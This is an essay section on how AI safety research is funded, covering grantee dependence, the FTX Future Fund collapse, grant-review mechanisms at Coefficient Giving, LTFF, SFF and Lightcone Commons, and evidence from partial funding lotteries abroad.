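Coefficient Giving has enough grantees for a proper survey. Its three technical investigators averaged about 67 grants each in 2025. If two-thirds of grantees replied, which is typical for CEP's surveys, each investigator would have about 45 responses, well above the ten that Buteau and colleagues required. Keeping written comments anonymous would be harder, because only a few groups work on some of these topics and an investigator might recognise a grantee from one sentence about her research.

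### Plans that follow the money

In the same article, Open Philanthropy staff admitted that their casual remarks could distort grantees' work. When an officer suggested an activity, grantees occasionally came back with a major proposal for it, even when they thought it was a bad idea. Other people took an officer's mild interest as encouragement and spent a lot of time planning a project that Open Philanthropy had never seriously considered. This admission is unusually good evidence of dependence, because a funder has little to gain from making it.

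To limit the problem, officers learned to say when a suggestion was only a passing thought, and to ask grantees what they would say if complaining about the funder among themselves. A reader proposed paying a bonus to grantees who had changed the funder's mind about something important. The reply was that such prizes could take a lot of work to get right.

Dependence can also affect which jobs researchers take, as with the theorists who reportedly settled for empirical work. People in every profession take the jobs available to some extent, but this matters more when several employers depend on the same donor, because a theorist who leaves one may find that the others want much the same work.

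Uncertain funding may also make research more expensive. In a discussion of pay at charities linked to effective altruism, one commenter wanted a higher salary when funding was less certain, to cover the cost of changing careers or living on savings if the money ran out. One comment doesn't show how common this view is, but the reasoning would apply to anyone whose skills few other employers want.

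### When the FTX Future Fund collapsed

The clearest case of money disappearing is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022, when its staff resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) describes a "sizable funding gap" in several fields, including AI risk. Good Ventures withdrew from some subjects in 2024 because of its own priorities, but the Future Fund's grantees lost their money because FTX had failed, and neither good research nor careful reporting to their grant officers would have protected them.

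AI safety had two large funders at the time, so the collapse also shows that a second funder protects the field better than it protects a particular organisation, which is safer only if it gets money from both. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the other. An organisation with one funder has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. If it gets half its budget from each, that chance falls to 0.25%, but it has a 9.5% chance of losing half. Most organisations would prefer to split their funding this way, because they can survive losing half their budget more easily than losing all of it.

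The Future Fund may also have made its grantees more vulnerable. One writer argued that its arrival in early 2022 pushed up salaries across effective altruism, and that salaries mostly stayed high after it collapsed. An organisation that had raised its pay would then have needed more money from the remaining donors.

Open Philanthropy later expanded its work on catastrophic risks, partly because of the upheavals of those years. The expansion probably helped some projects that had lost their funding, but it would also have made the field more dependent on one organisation.

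A second funder can be useful even if it is small. Timaeus, the interpretability group, got its first $143,000 in August 2023 from four people whom Manifund had given grantmaking budgets, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund was raising money and picked this example because it had gone well, but it still shows that a new group can start without the field's largest funder and win that funder's support later.

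In another discussion of funding, a commenter warned that charities that turned to donors outside effective altruism might have to change their work to suit them. An organisation with several donors has more donors to satisfy, although it can refuse any one of them more easily.

### Criticism that people keep to themselves

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known account of fear of losing funding. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) for lacking a rigorous and safe method. They called it the most emotionally draining paper they had written and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors through disagreements over it. Some of these disagreements were about whether funders in effective altruism would refuse to support them and their institutions afterwards.

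Cremer and Kemp's account is good evidence that people close to the project took this danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that a funder would have punished them. Fear of losing a grant may still keep a researcher quiet, even if her grant officer would have welcomed the criticism. Cremer and Kemp did publish, under their own names, so their case can't show how many others gave up.

A group of critics later argued that this fear was common in effective altruism. When challenged to give examples, they said there were bound to be few, because people who are afraid don't publish. They also pointed to several people who had replied to their post that they had kept quiet for fear of losing money or access. A sceptic who had published a critique of GiveWell answered that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked which major critics other than Cremer and Kemp had suffered serious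 consequences.

A lack of published criticism is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right. Testimony from people who say they kept quiet is better evidence, although they chose to respond to a post about this problem.

Funded researchers have a reason not to criticise their funders. *Luck of the Draw* describes the head of a nonprofit who found his program officer arrogant and contemptuous but acted grateful because he was afraid of losing the foundation's support. In AI safety, some of the most detailed complaints came from people with less to lose. Green-Lowe and Habryka, for example, spoke out after their organisations had been refused support or had lost it.

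Funders that explain their decisions may attract more of these complaints. EA Funds, quoted in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, believed it usually made decisions faster than Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview, and suspected that people thought it slow partly because it discussed its decisions so openly. A funder that says little may therefore look better than it is. Praise from current grantees is also hard to interpret, because they would have reason to praise a bad officer too.

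An outside organisation could run an anonymous survey asking researchers whether they had held back a criticism of a funder in the past year, and what share of their income came from that funder. If researchers who got 80% of their income from Coefficient Giving held back far more often than those who got 20%, dependence would be a likely cause. The organisation would also have to find people who had left the field after a rejection, since they no longer have a grant to protect.

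## Rules and institutions that limit a grantmaker's discretion

A funder that learns from a survey that its grantees are afraid to complain still needs some way to correct its officers' mistakes. Mistaken rejections are harder to review than mistaken grants, because a rejection usually leaves only a disappointed applicant, while a grant leaves a file, a grantee and perhaps some poor results to examine.

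### Sign-off at Coefficient Giving

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's program officers wrote up the case for each grant and answered a list of key questions. Karnofsky and Tuna asked about whatever they found counterintuitive and decided whether to sign off. Their main aim was to find out how far they could trust the officer, so they didn't try to understand every grant fully. When a question was hard to resolve, they tended to defer to whoever knew the most.

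Karnofsky was also experimenting with what he called a "50/40/10" rule. He and Tuna wanted to understand and be excited about at least 50% of an officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they wanted to see how someone with more background might find the grants very exciting, even if they weren't convinced. They would accept the last 10% without seeing the case for it, if the risks were manageable.

Under this rule, an officer with $50 million would spend at least $25 million on grants that her leaders understood and liked. She could spend $20 million on grants they found plausible and $5 million on grants they took on trust, so half the money could go to projects that hadn't convinced them. If she wanted to put $8 million into grants that made no sense to them, she would have to cut $3 million of those grants or explain them better.

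The rule limits how unusual a portfolio can be as a whole, so an officer could make room for odd grants by adding safe ones. Each extra $1 million in grants made on trust would require another $5 million in grants that her leaders liked. Karnofsky gave no example of a grant that he or Tuna had refused, so it is hard to say how often their questions changed a decision.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have said whether it still uses the rule. A typical grant now needs one extra sign-off, which is quick, but senior staff have a lot to oversee. According to Berger, Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, already oversaw biosecurity, scientific research, and global health research and development when she took over responsibility for its AI work in March 2025. Peter Favaloro took over the technical team's grantmaking in late 2024, after the team had searched for a senior outside hire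 with long experience of AI safety research and failed to find one.

The clearest case of someone overruling the officers came in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding whole subjects, but that decision didn't test the officers' reasoning about any particular grant.

### Averaging scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9.

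The higher threshold gave sceptics more power. Suppose two managers gave a project the maximum of +5 and a third gave it −2. The average is 2.67, which passes a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 2.9, so at 2.9 one moderately worried manager could block a project that two colleagues thought outstanding. With a threshold of 2.0, the third manager would have needed to score it −4 or lower to block it.

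That is useful protection against harmful grants, but it conflicts with the champion rule that some venture capitalists use to find outliers. It also works only if colleagues score applications too. If nobody else scored an application, the first manager presumably decided it alone. A record of the individual scores would show how often colleagues reversed the first manager's decision, and in which direction.

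### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) preserves disagreements among its judges, called recommenders, instead of averaging their views. In its S-process, short for "simulation process", each recommender draws a curve for each application showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant gets more money, until another dollar adds nothing. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values giving each of them more money to direct.

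Software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, the funder's next dollars go to the recommender he currently values most, and that recommender's dollars go to the application she currently values most. Both values then fall a little along their curves, and the software repeats the step until the budget runs out. A recommender's curve for an application is based on the total it has received from everyone, so she doesn't pay again for something a colleague has already funded.

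Suppose a funder trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally and has $400,000 to divide between two applications, one for theory and one for a benchmark. To keep the example short, the software moves $100,000 at a time and the recommenders take turns. The table shows how much each of them values each $100,000.

| Money for the project | Ana: theory | Ana: benchmark | Ben: theory | Ben: benchmark |
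|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Third $100,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives the theory project $100,000, a grant she values at 9. Ben gives the benchmark $100,000, which he values at 8. Ana values a second $100,000 for theory at 6 and a second $100,000 for the benchmark at 4, so she chooses theory again. Ben gives the benchmark another $100,000. Each project ends up with $200,000, although Ben thinks the theory project is worthless.

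If the software averaged their values instead, the benchmark would get $300,000 and theory $100,000. If both had to agree, theory would get nothing. The S-process therefore allows a project to be funded when only one trusted judge values it highly. Ben can prevent that funding only by persuading Ana to value the project less or the funder to trust her judgment less.

Ana can also exploit the process by understating a score. Suppose she values the first $100,000 for the benchmark at 10, more than anything else. If she enters 10, the software uses her first turn on the benchmark, and theory ends up with only $100,000. If she enters 5, as in the table, Ben pays for the benchmark and theory gets $200,000. By her true values, the dishonest score gets her a better result (29 points against 26).

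The defence against gaming is that the funder decides last. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, explained in Chen's podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the funder should check whether anyone is gaming the system. A funder who had planned to give $2 million can see where it would go, read the recommenders' reasoning and cut the amount to $200,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thought gaming was possible but would be obvious. He knows the process well, having served as an SFF recommender four times, but he would be least likely to notice gaming that succeeded.

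### Evidence from SFF's rounds

The 2025 results suggest that recommenders can gain or lose influence. SFF had two special tracks, for freedom and fairness, with three recommenders each, and expected each track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million. SFF reports that the freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. Tallinn's view of the recommenders probably explains much of the difference. The recommenders' own curves also matter, because a recommender who sees little worth funding has less use for the money.

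Some large grants came almost entirely from one track. The research group PIBBSS received $1,014,000, with $1,002,000 from freedom-track recommenders and $12,000 from the six main-track recommenders. The freedom-track recommenders may have backed a group that the others would have turned down, or the others may have liked PIBBSS too and stopped once their colleagues had given enough.

Recommenders also question each other's answers. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round described a colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million well. After the recommender objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another recommender, who may have been that colleague, commented that the figures had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. The discussion changed the software's inputs, but not necessarily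 which grants were made.

This scrutiny is thin for the amount of money involved. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, and in 2026 they directed about $5 million each, or roughly $170,000 per expected hour. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that long. Even at 90 hours, a recommender would direct about $56,000 per hour, about twice what each of Coefficient Giving's technical investigators handled per working hour in 2025 (roughly $26,000). SFF's critic added that nobody there is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, so a recommender may never learn how her choices turned out.

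SFF's managers can also restrict what its other grantmakers fund. Habryka said that in 2026 they blocked all "speculation grants" to advocacy groups, which are quick grants made from personal budgets. He estimated that this affected about 25 organisations and delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. Habryka was about to launch a rival process, which gave him a reason to stress SFF's faults, but *SFF is very suboptimal* also described new rules meant to keep out many advocacy projects. If Habryka is right, the block changed more decisions at once than any argument between recommenders did, and it applied regardless of each grant's merits.

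### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka's alternative to SFF, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 with the same basic method and fewer rules. It plans to run a round every three months, while SFF runs one a year. It has no special tracks or compulsory meetings, and it doesn't share SFF's requirement that every recommender at least skim every application, so evaluators can stick to subjects they know (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

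Any donor who expects to give about $50,000 or more in a round can join, read the applications and withdraw before the final commitment. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a donor with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and one with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000. The second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

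Lightcone Commons also lets donors give someone a budget for immediate grants and judge the choices afterwards. If she gives a project $10,000 today and evaluators recommend money for the project in the next round, the first $10,000 refills her budget. If they don't, her budget stays smaller. She needs nobody's permission beforehand, and few other arrangements in the field combine such wide discretion with an automatic consequence for choices that others think poor.

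Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so an evaluator earns $100,000 on $5 million. This fee rewards evaluators for gaining donors' trust, which may encourage careful work. It may also encourage them to recommend what donors already like, and they earn nothing for persuading a donor to keep her money.

No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant. This helps unusual research that most people undervalue, but it also lets one enthusiast fund something dangerous even if the others object, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment, but the donor can still send the money directly.

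### Scoring rubrics and the fear of gaming

Green-Lowe wanted funders to commit to written criteria before judging applications. For five years, he had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their income. Independent judges scored qualities that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the totals.

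An officer who wants to favour a friend under such a system has to lie about a specific criterion, which Green-Lowe thought most people at charities would find distasteful. A published rubric also lets outsiders criticise the criteria. He gave the example of a disability charity's rubric, which he thought was wrong to award five times more points for having disabled people in leadership than for showing that a project was needed.

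When Green-Lowe asked an LTFF manager about formal criteria, the manager replied that no functional fund in the world had any, which Green-Lowe's examples disprove. Another grantmaker raised a more serious objection, fearing that advocacy groups scored on their meetings with Congress would book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Karnofsky made the same argument in general terms in 2017, adding that once some applicants game the criteria, others may have to do so to compete.

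Green-Lowe answered that a funder can add a score for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until cheating is harder than doing the work. Restaurants, for example, know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and they pass by cleaning the kitchen. He accepted that a one-page checklist would fail for a billion-dollar grant, but thought few groups would bother to game a five-page rubric for $1 million. He also wanted officers to be able to overrule the total score if they explained why in writing.

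His answer works best where the items on the checklist are close to the goal. Clean beds are most of what a shelter is supposed to provide, but a meeting with a congressional aide may achieve nothing. Green-Lowe himself argued that funders get almost no feedback on which AI governance grants succeed. If so, they also can't tell whether a rubric's weights are right. One LTFF manager had hoped to compare projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

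A rubric would still help with consistency. If an officer gave one group 2 out of 5 for political skill and another 4, her manager could ask what the difference was. Karnofsky's worry about rigid processes applies less to Green-Lowe's rubric, which officers could overrule, than to a fixed formula. Green-Lowe estimated that designing and explaining the criteria would cost only half a percent of the grant budget, or at least $600,000 a year at Open Philanthropy's scale.

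Grantmakers at large funders described their work to Kim, and none seemed to judge proposals against an explicit written strategy. She suggested that funders publish detailed project plans and then look for people to carry them out. Officers could then no longer reject a good idea because of who proposed it, but whoever wrote the plans would gain a great deal of influence.

### Scrutiny from outside

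Outsiders can question a funder only about what they can see. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, which come out long after the decisions and don't explain them. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving's database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work, and that the organisation might scrap it. Manifund's *Trace* combines public records of AI safety grants from many funders. It makes patterns easier to spot, but it can't include undisclosed grants or rejected applications.

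Habryka complained that Coefficient Giving's staff had stopped publishing their thinking, so outsiders could no longer check it. That is an overstatement, since Mendel and Muehlhauser have both written at length about their work, but neither discussed the arguments for and against a series of individual grants.

Funders sometimes admit mistakes. In March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2024 had been too slow, and that it had been slow to hire staff for information security, which no one had clearly been responsible for in years. These admissions are unusual because they concern grants the organisation failed to make. They probably didn't cause the change of course, since the 2025 technical call had opened the month before and the leaders had evidently already changed their minds. Berger also didn't name any proposal that staff should have funded, so no applicant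 could use the admissions to reopen a refusal.

Public criticism has had some small, quick results. After *SFF is very suboptimal* appeared, the head of the organisation that runs SFF's rounds searched the edit log, found four notes that the software had damaged and offered to restore them. He also corrected several of the critic's claims. But another recommender wrote in the same discussion that SFF had suggested the recommender wait until September, when it would settle a policy, before writing publicly about their main concern. By then the criticism would have come too late to influence the policy.

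Competition from other funders can be a stronger check, because a second funder doesn't need to persuade the first one. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that other donors could correct its blind spots, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting technical research before its own team expanded. But that fund was too small to make up for the delay in that expansion. Its 2025 budget was about $15 million, roughly a seventh of the increase in Coefficient Giving's technical grants that year.

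New funders may also be less independent than they look. Tallinn and Moskovitz were due to supply about $15 million of the roughly $24 million in Lightcone Commons' first round. Two of its seven confirmed evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, had been SFF recommenders the year before, so they may evaluate applicants they had already turned down at SFF.

Much larger sums may come from people at AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). These donors may have different preferences from Moskovitz's officers. But a group that wants strict rules for AI companies, or publishes damaging tests of Anthropic's models, might reasonably wonder how these donors would judge its work.

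Their money could also disappear at the same time as other funders'. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI. If the same crash would stop both funders in the earlier example, a grantee's yearly chance of losing both would be 5% instead of 0.25%.

### Second chances for refused proposals

Most of these checks apply only when someone wants to make a grant. At Coefficient Giving, an officer needs sign-off to approve a grant but not to reject one. Applicants it invited to revise and resubmit in 2025 went back to the same team. At LTFF, averaging the scores meant that a proposal the first manager disliked could still be funded, but only if colleagues chose to score it.

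SFF has a check on wrong refusals. An application normally needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round, but a recommender can bring in an application without one if she evaluates it herself. However, recommenders may not have time to use this power. The critic said SFF had asked them to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications in about an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. Even after learning of the exception, Habryka wouldn't tell applicants that the speculation grant was optional "in any meaningful way".

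Lightcone Commons makes it easier to get a second opinion on a proposal by importing live applications from LTFF and Manifund, so applicants can reach other donors without filling out a new form. Later evaluators will also be able to read comments from earlier rounds, which could save time or spread one person's mistake.

SFF gave extra money in 2024 after Good Ventures withdrew, which is the best evidence that a second funder can make up for another's refusal. But SFF was making up for a donor's change of priorities, not a grant officer's misjudgment of a proposal.

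A funder could also have a second officer reread the proposals that the first one refused. In the earlier example, where reviewers back 30% of excellent proposals and 10% of bad ones, about 32 of every 400 refused proposals would be excellent. A second, independent reader would back about 10 of those, along with 37 bad ones. That is worthwhile if an excellent grant does more than about four times as much good as a bad one does harm, but the second officer would have to read all 400 proposals.

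The funder could save much of that time by rereading only the proposals the first officer was unsure about. Judging by the TASTE study, a second reader is most likely to reverse a refusal when the first officer was hesitant.

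## Trials of partial lotteries

A funder could also draw lots among the proposals its first officer was unsure about. In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the proposals they think are clearly best, reject those they think are clearly weak, and choose among the rest at random.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and has money for 20. Its reviewers accept 10 and reject 60. The funder then draws 10 winners from the remaining 30, each of which has a one in three chance.

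The wider the middle band, the less an officer's taste matters. Suppose one officer ranks all 100 proposals and would fund her top 20 if there were no lottery. The table shows how many of those 20 would get money on average with different bands.

| Accepted outright | Entered in the draw | Winners drawn | Rejected outright | Officer's top 20 funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
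| 18 | 4 | 2 | 78 | 19 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

With 30 proposals in the draw, one that she ranks 15th and a colleague ranks 35th has the same chance of funding whichever of them reads it. But if she ranks a proposal 8th and her colleague ranks it 50th, whether it is funded still depends entirely on which of them reads it.

### Why leave anything to chance

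Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They thought reviewers could identify bad proposals but couldn't rank the good ones, so the existing system was "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They also worried about the power of individual reviewers. When a funder can afford only one proposal in ten, a single hostile reviewer can often block a proposal, and a few reviewers can change the direction of a field.

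In their version, no proposal would win outright. If the NIH had money for 10% of proposals, reviewers would select perhaps the best 20–30% and a computer would draw the winners from those. Program officers could still help someone who kept qualifying and losing, or a field that had been unlucky.

Losing proposals would go into the next draw four months later, which would save researchers from rewriting them. But the odds would get worse. If 25 new proposals qualified for each draw, 10 won and the rest stayed in, the chance of winning would fall from 40% in the first draw to 25% in the second and 18% in the third.

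*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) makes a different argument, based on applicants' time. In its model, a researcher keeps improving her proposal as long as the better chance of a grant is worth more to her than the research she gives up. When grants are scarce, applicants can lose nearly as much research to writing proposals as the grants pay for.

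A lottery weakens this incentive. If the funder draws half as many winners, each qualifying applicant has half the chance of a grant and reason to make only half the effort, so the effort spent per grant stays the same. A lottery that admits 45% of applicants and funds 15% therefore wastes no more effort per grant than an ordinary competition that funds 45%. However, the average winning project is less valuable than it would be if the funder picked the best of those that qualified. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model rather than taking them from data, and they left out the time reviewers spend.

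### Choosing the band

Somebody has to decide which proposals are too close to call. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, based the decision on how uncertain the reviewers' scores are. Their method has five steps:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for the fact that some members score more strictly than others.
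3. The model gives each proposal an expected rank, which is 1 plus the probability that each rival is better.
4. Staff draw a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal they can afford.
5. Around each expected rank they mark a range with a 50% chance of containing the true rank. They fund proposals whose whole range is better than the line, reject those whose whole range is worse and draw lots among the rest.

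Suppose proposal A has a 60% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, while B has an 80% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. B's is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. An ordinary ranking would list them as first, second and third and would not show that A and B are nearly level.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to scores that five panels had given fellowship applications in February 2020. The medical panel had discussed 14 applications and could fund seven. The method would have funded five, rejected five and drawn two winners by lot from the other four. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn two from four, and the other three panels would have needed no draw. Across all five panels, only four of the 32 fellowships would have depended on the draw.

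The draws were small partly because the foundation wanted them to be. Heyard and colleagues called the 50% range "a political choice", made because lotteries are controversial. A 90% range would have put more applications into the draw. The model can estimate how uncertain a ranking is, but the funder has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a lottery.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, found a problem with this reasoning. They proved that a funder who fully trusts such a model never needs a lottery, because some fixed choice will always do at least as well on average. A lottery makes sense when the funder doesn't trust its own probabilities. If it can fund only one of two proposals and has no idea which is better, it might pick the worse one. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever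 that is.

Their method, MERIT, applies this idea to many proposals. Each proposal gets a range of plausible scores, which can run from the lowest score it received to the highest. MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded, assuming the true order is the least favourable one that the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range is higher, whereas a lottery among all proposals above a threshold can.

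A small AI safety fund would find MERIT easier to use than the Swiss method, which relied on panels of 14 to 29 people. But if only two officers score a proposal, they may agree by chance, which would make the proposal's range far too narrow.

In both the simple example and the Swiss method, a small change in a proposal's rank or score can greatly change its chance of selection. In the example, moving up from 41st place to 40th raises that chance from zero to 33%, and moving from 11th to 10th raises it from 33% to 100%. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used real scores from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, and found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

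They proposed making a proposal's chance of funding rise linearly with its score. If the scores in the example were evenly spaced, the funder could accept the top 10 proposals and give the next 20 proposals chances falling from 97.5% to 2.5% in steps of five percentage points. It would still fund 20 proposals, but moving one place in the ranking would change a proposal's chance by at most five points.

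### Five schemes

Funders have used lotteries in different ways. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using them in 2013 to award grants for unusual health research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced one in 2017 for its Experiment! programme. The Swiss foundation uses one for applications near its funding line. The British Academy has drawn the winners of its small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. Another German foundation, which supports new ideas in university teaching, put a lottery at the start of its Freiraum programme in 2023.

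| Scheme | Largest grant | Refused before the draw | Settled by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | NZ$150,000 | 78%, by expert panels | Every grant |
| Volkswagen Foundation | €120,000 | Roughly 80% or more, by staff | Half of the grants |
| Swiss fellowships | Two years abroad | Most unsuccessful applicants, by panels | Cases near the funding line |
| British Academy | £10,000 | About 40%, by its fellows | Every grant |
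| Freiraum | €400,000 | 4%, as ineligible | Who may submit a full proposal |

In New Zealand, chance mattered less than the table suggests. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the council received 394 applications between 2013 and 2019. Panels of three refused 308 of them, and only 30 lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018, the council funded every application its panels had approved, so it didn't need a draw.

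### Whether applicants accept a lottery

Liu and colleagues surveyed the New Zealand applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour of using a lottery and 37% were against.

Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panels had refused. Winners were much more likely to reply, which inflates the overall approval rate. The best evidence comes from 50 applicants who answered in 2019 before they knew their results. Of these, 74% approved. Ten researchers said that if other grants used a lottery, outstanding applications should be funded without entering it, as they are in the three-band version.

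*Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the Volkswagen Foundation, reports that the foundation's evaluators interviewed grant winners and that 92% of respondents thought the procedure promoted equal opportunities. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* pointed out that the views of unsuccessful applicants are unclear. The foundation reported that no applicant had complained, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to stay quiet. In Switzerland, panel members had mixed reactions that grew more favourable with time, and applicants reacted less than the Swiss foundation had expected, according to a conference report by EMBO, a European life sciences organisation.

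*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.6% of applicants to Freiraum preferred the lottery to ordinary review and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. Most liked the smaller workload, but only 35% favoured the lottery on fairness and 25% on the quality of the winning projects.

### Who wins, and what it costs

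After the Volkswagen Foundation introduced its draw, women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications. Women were better represented among younger researchers, who gained most from the draw. At Freiraum, women's share of the grants rose from 38% in 2022, when the foundation took applications in order of arrival, to about 47% in the two lottery years.

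At the British Academy, much of the increase in winners' diversity came from a more diverse pool of applicants. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Interim figures for all non-white researchers suggest that the draw itself also helped. They rose from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The Academy's chief executive hadn't expected the announcement of a lottery to attract people who had never thought of applying.

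All of these comparisons are between one period and a later one, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

The evidence that lotteries save applicants time is weaker. In New Zealand, 75% of surveyed applicants said they had spent as long on their applications as they would have without a lottery, and only 16% said they had spent less. This isn't a strong test of Gross and Bergstrom's model, because applicants still had good reason to work hard to get past the panel. The panel was the main obstacle, since only 22% of applications qualified for the draw and 14% won.

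A partial lottery may increase the total time spent applying if it attracts more applications. The British Academy received about 600 applications a round before it introduced its lottery and 1,200 in its 2025 round, of which it funded 18%. Even if each application had taken a third less time, the total time would have risen by a third.

Freiraum saved more by holding its draw before applicants wrote full proposals. In 2024, applicants submitted 5,792 eligible ideas of up to 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of them. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.1 million for a hypothetical competition in which most applicants wrote full proposals. Coefficient Giving's technical call already avoided much of that cost by asking for 300 words first.

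Freiraum also discarded more than 91% of the ideas before any expert read them. If 20 of the ideas had been outstanding, fewer than two would have survived on average. For a hits-based funder, that would be a very large loss to accept in order to save time.

### Whether the research was any good

The Volkswagen Foundation ran the most useful comparison of results. In each round, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals from the staff's shortlist. The foundation then put all the eligible proposals, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew the same number again, so that the jury's choices could be compared with a random selection from the same pool.

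In both groups, 60% of the projects led to publications, and the numbers of patent applications were similar. But the groups were small. If each had about 70 projects, the true difference in the share that published could be as much as 16 percentage points in either direction. Counting the projects that published anything also doesn't show whether the jury was better at spotting a breakthrough.

The British Academy can't yet say how its lottery affected the research. Grants last up to two years, so the first three years of the trial were too short to tell, and the Academy has extended it to 2028.

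### Objections

The most obvious objection to a draw is that it discards information, since an officer who has read 30 middling proposals probably has some idea which are better. Her opinion is worth less, though, when the proposals are close. By rough estimates based on the TASTE study, an AI safety researcher would choose correctly in about six of ten close pairs, against five for a coin toss, and in nearly nine of ten clear ones. A draw therefore loses little information if it is limited to close cases.

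Averaging reviewers' scores can put a proposal that one reviewer loves and two dislike into the middle band. A funder looking for a few big successes could let each officer fund one or two favourites outright instead of leaving them in the draw.

Officers also choose who enters the draw. In New Zealand, panels turned down about ten times as many applications as the lottery did. The Volkswagen Foundation received more than 5,000 applications in eight rounds, an average of over 600 a round. Its staff cut each round's applications to between 80 and 120 before the jury saw any. A funder can limit this discretion by fixing the width of the band before anyone scores a proposal and by asking a second officer to reread some of the rejections.

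Winning by luck might also damage a researcher's reputation. One Volkswagen grantee said nobody at his university cared how he had got the money. But Dagmar Simon, who evaluated the programme, attributed this mainly to the foundation's prestige and thought people would probably have viewed a less well-known funder differently.

Losing a lottery can be easier on applicants than an ordinary rejection. British Academy applicants who lost could tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and been unlucky. New Zealand's council tells such applicants that their proposal was "fundable but not funded". This label would help AI safety applicants who had to look for funding elsewhere, because funders in the field sometimes treat another funder's refusal as a warning.

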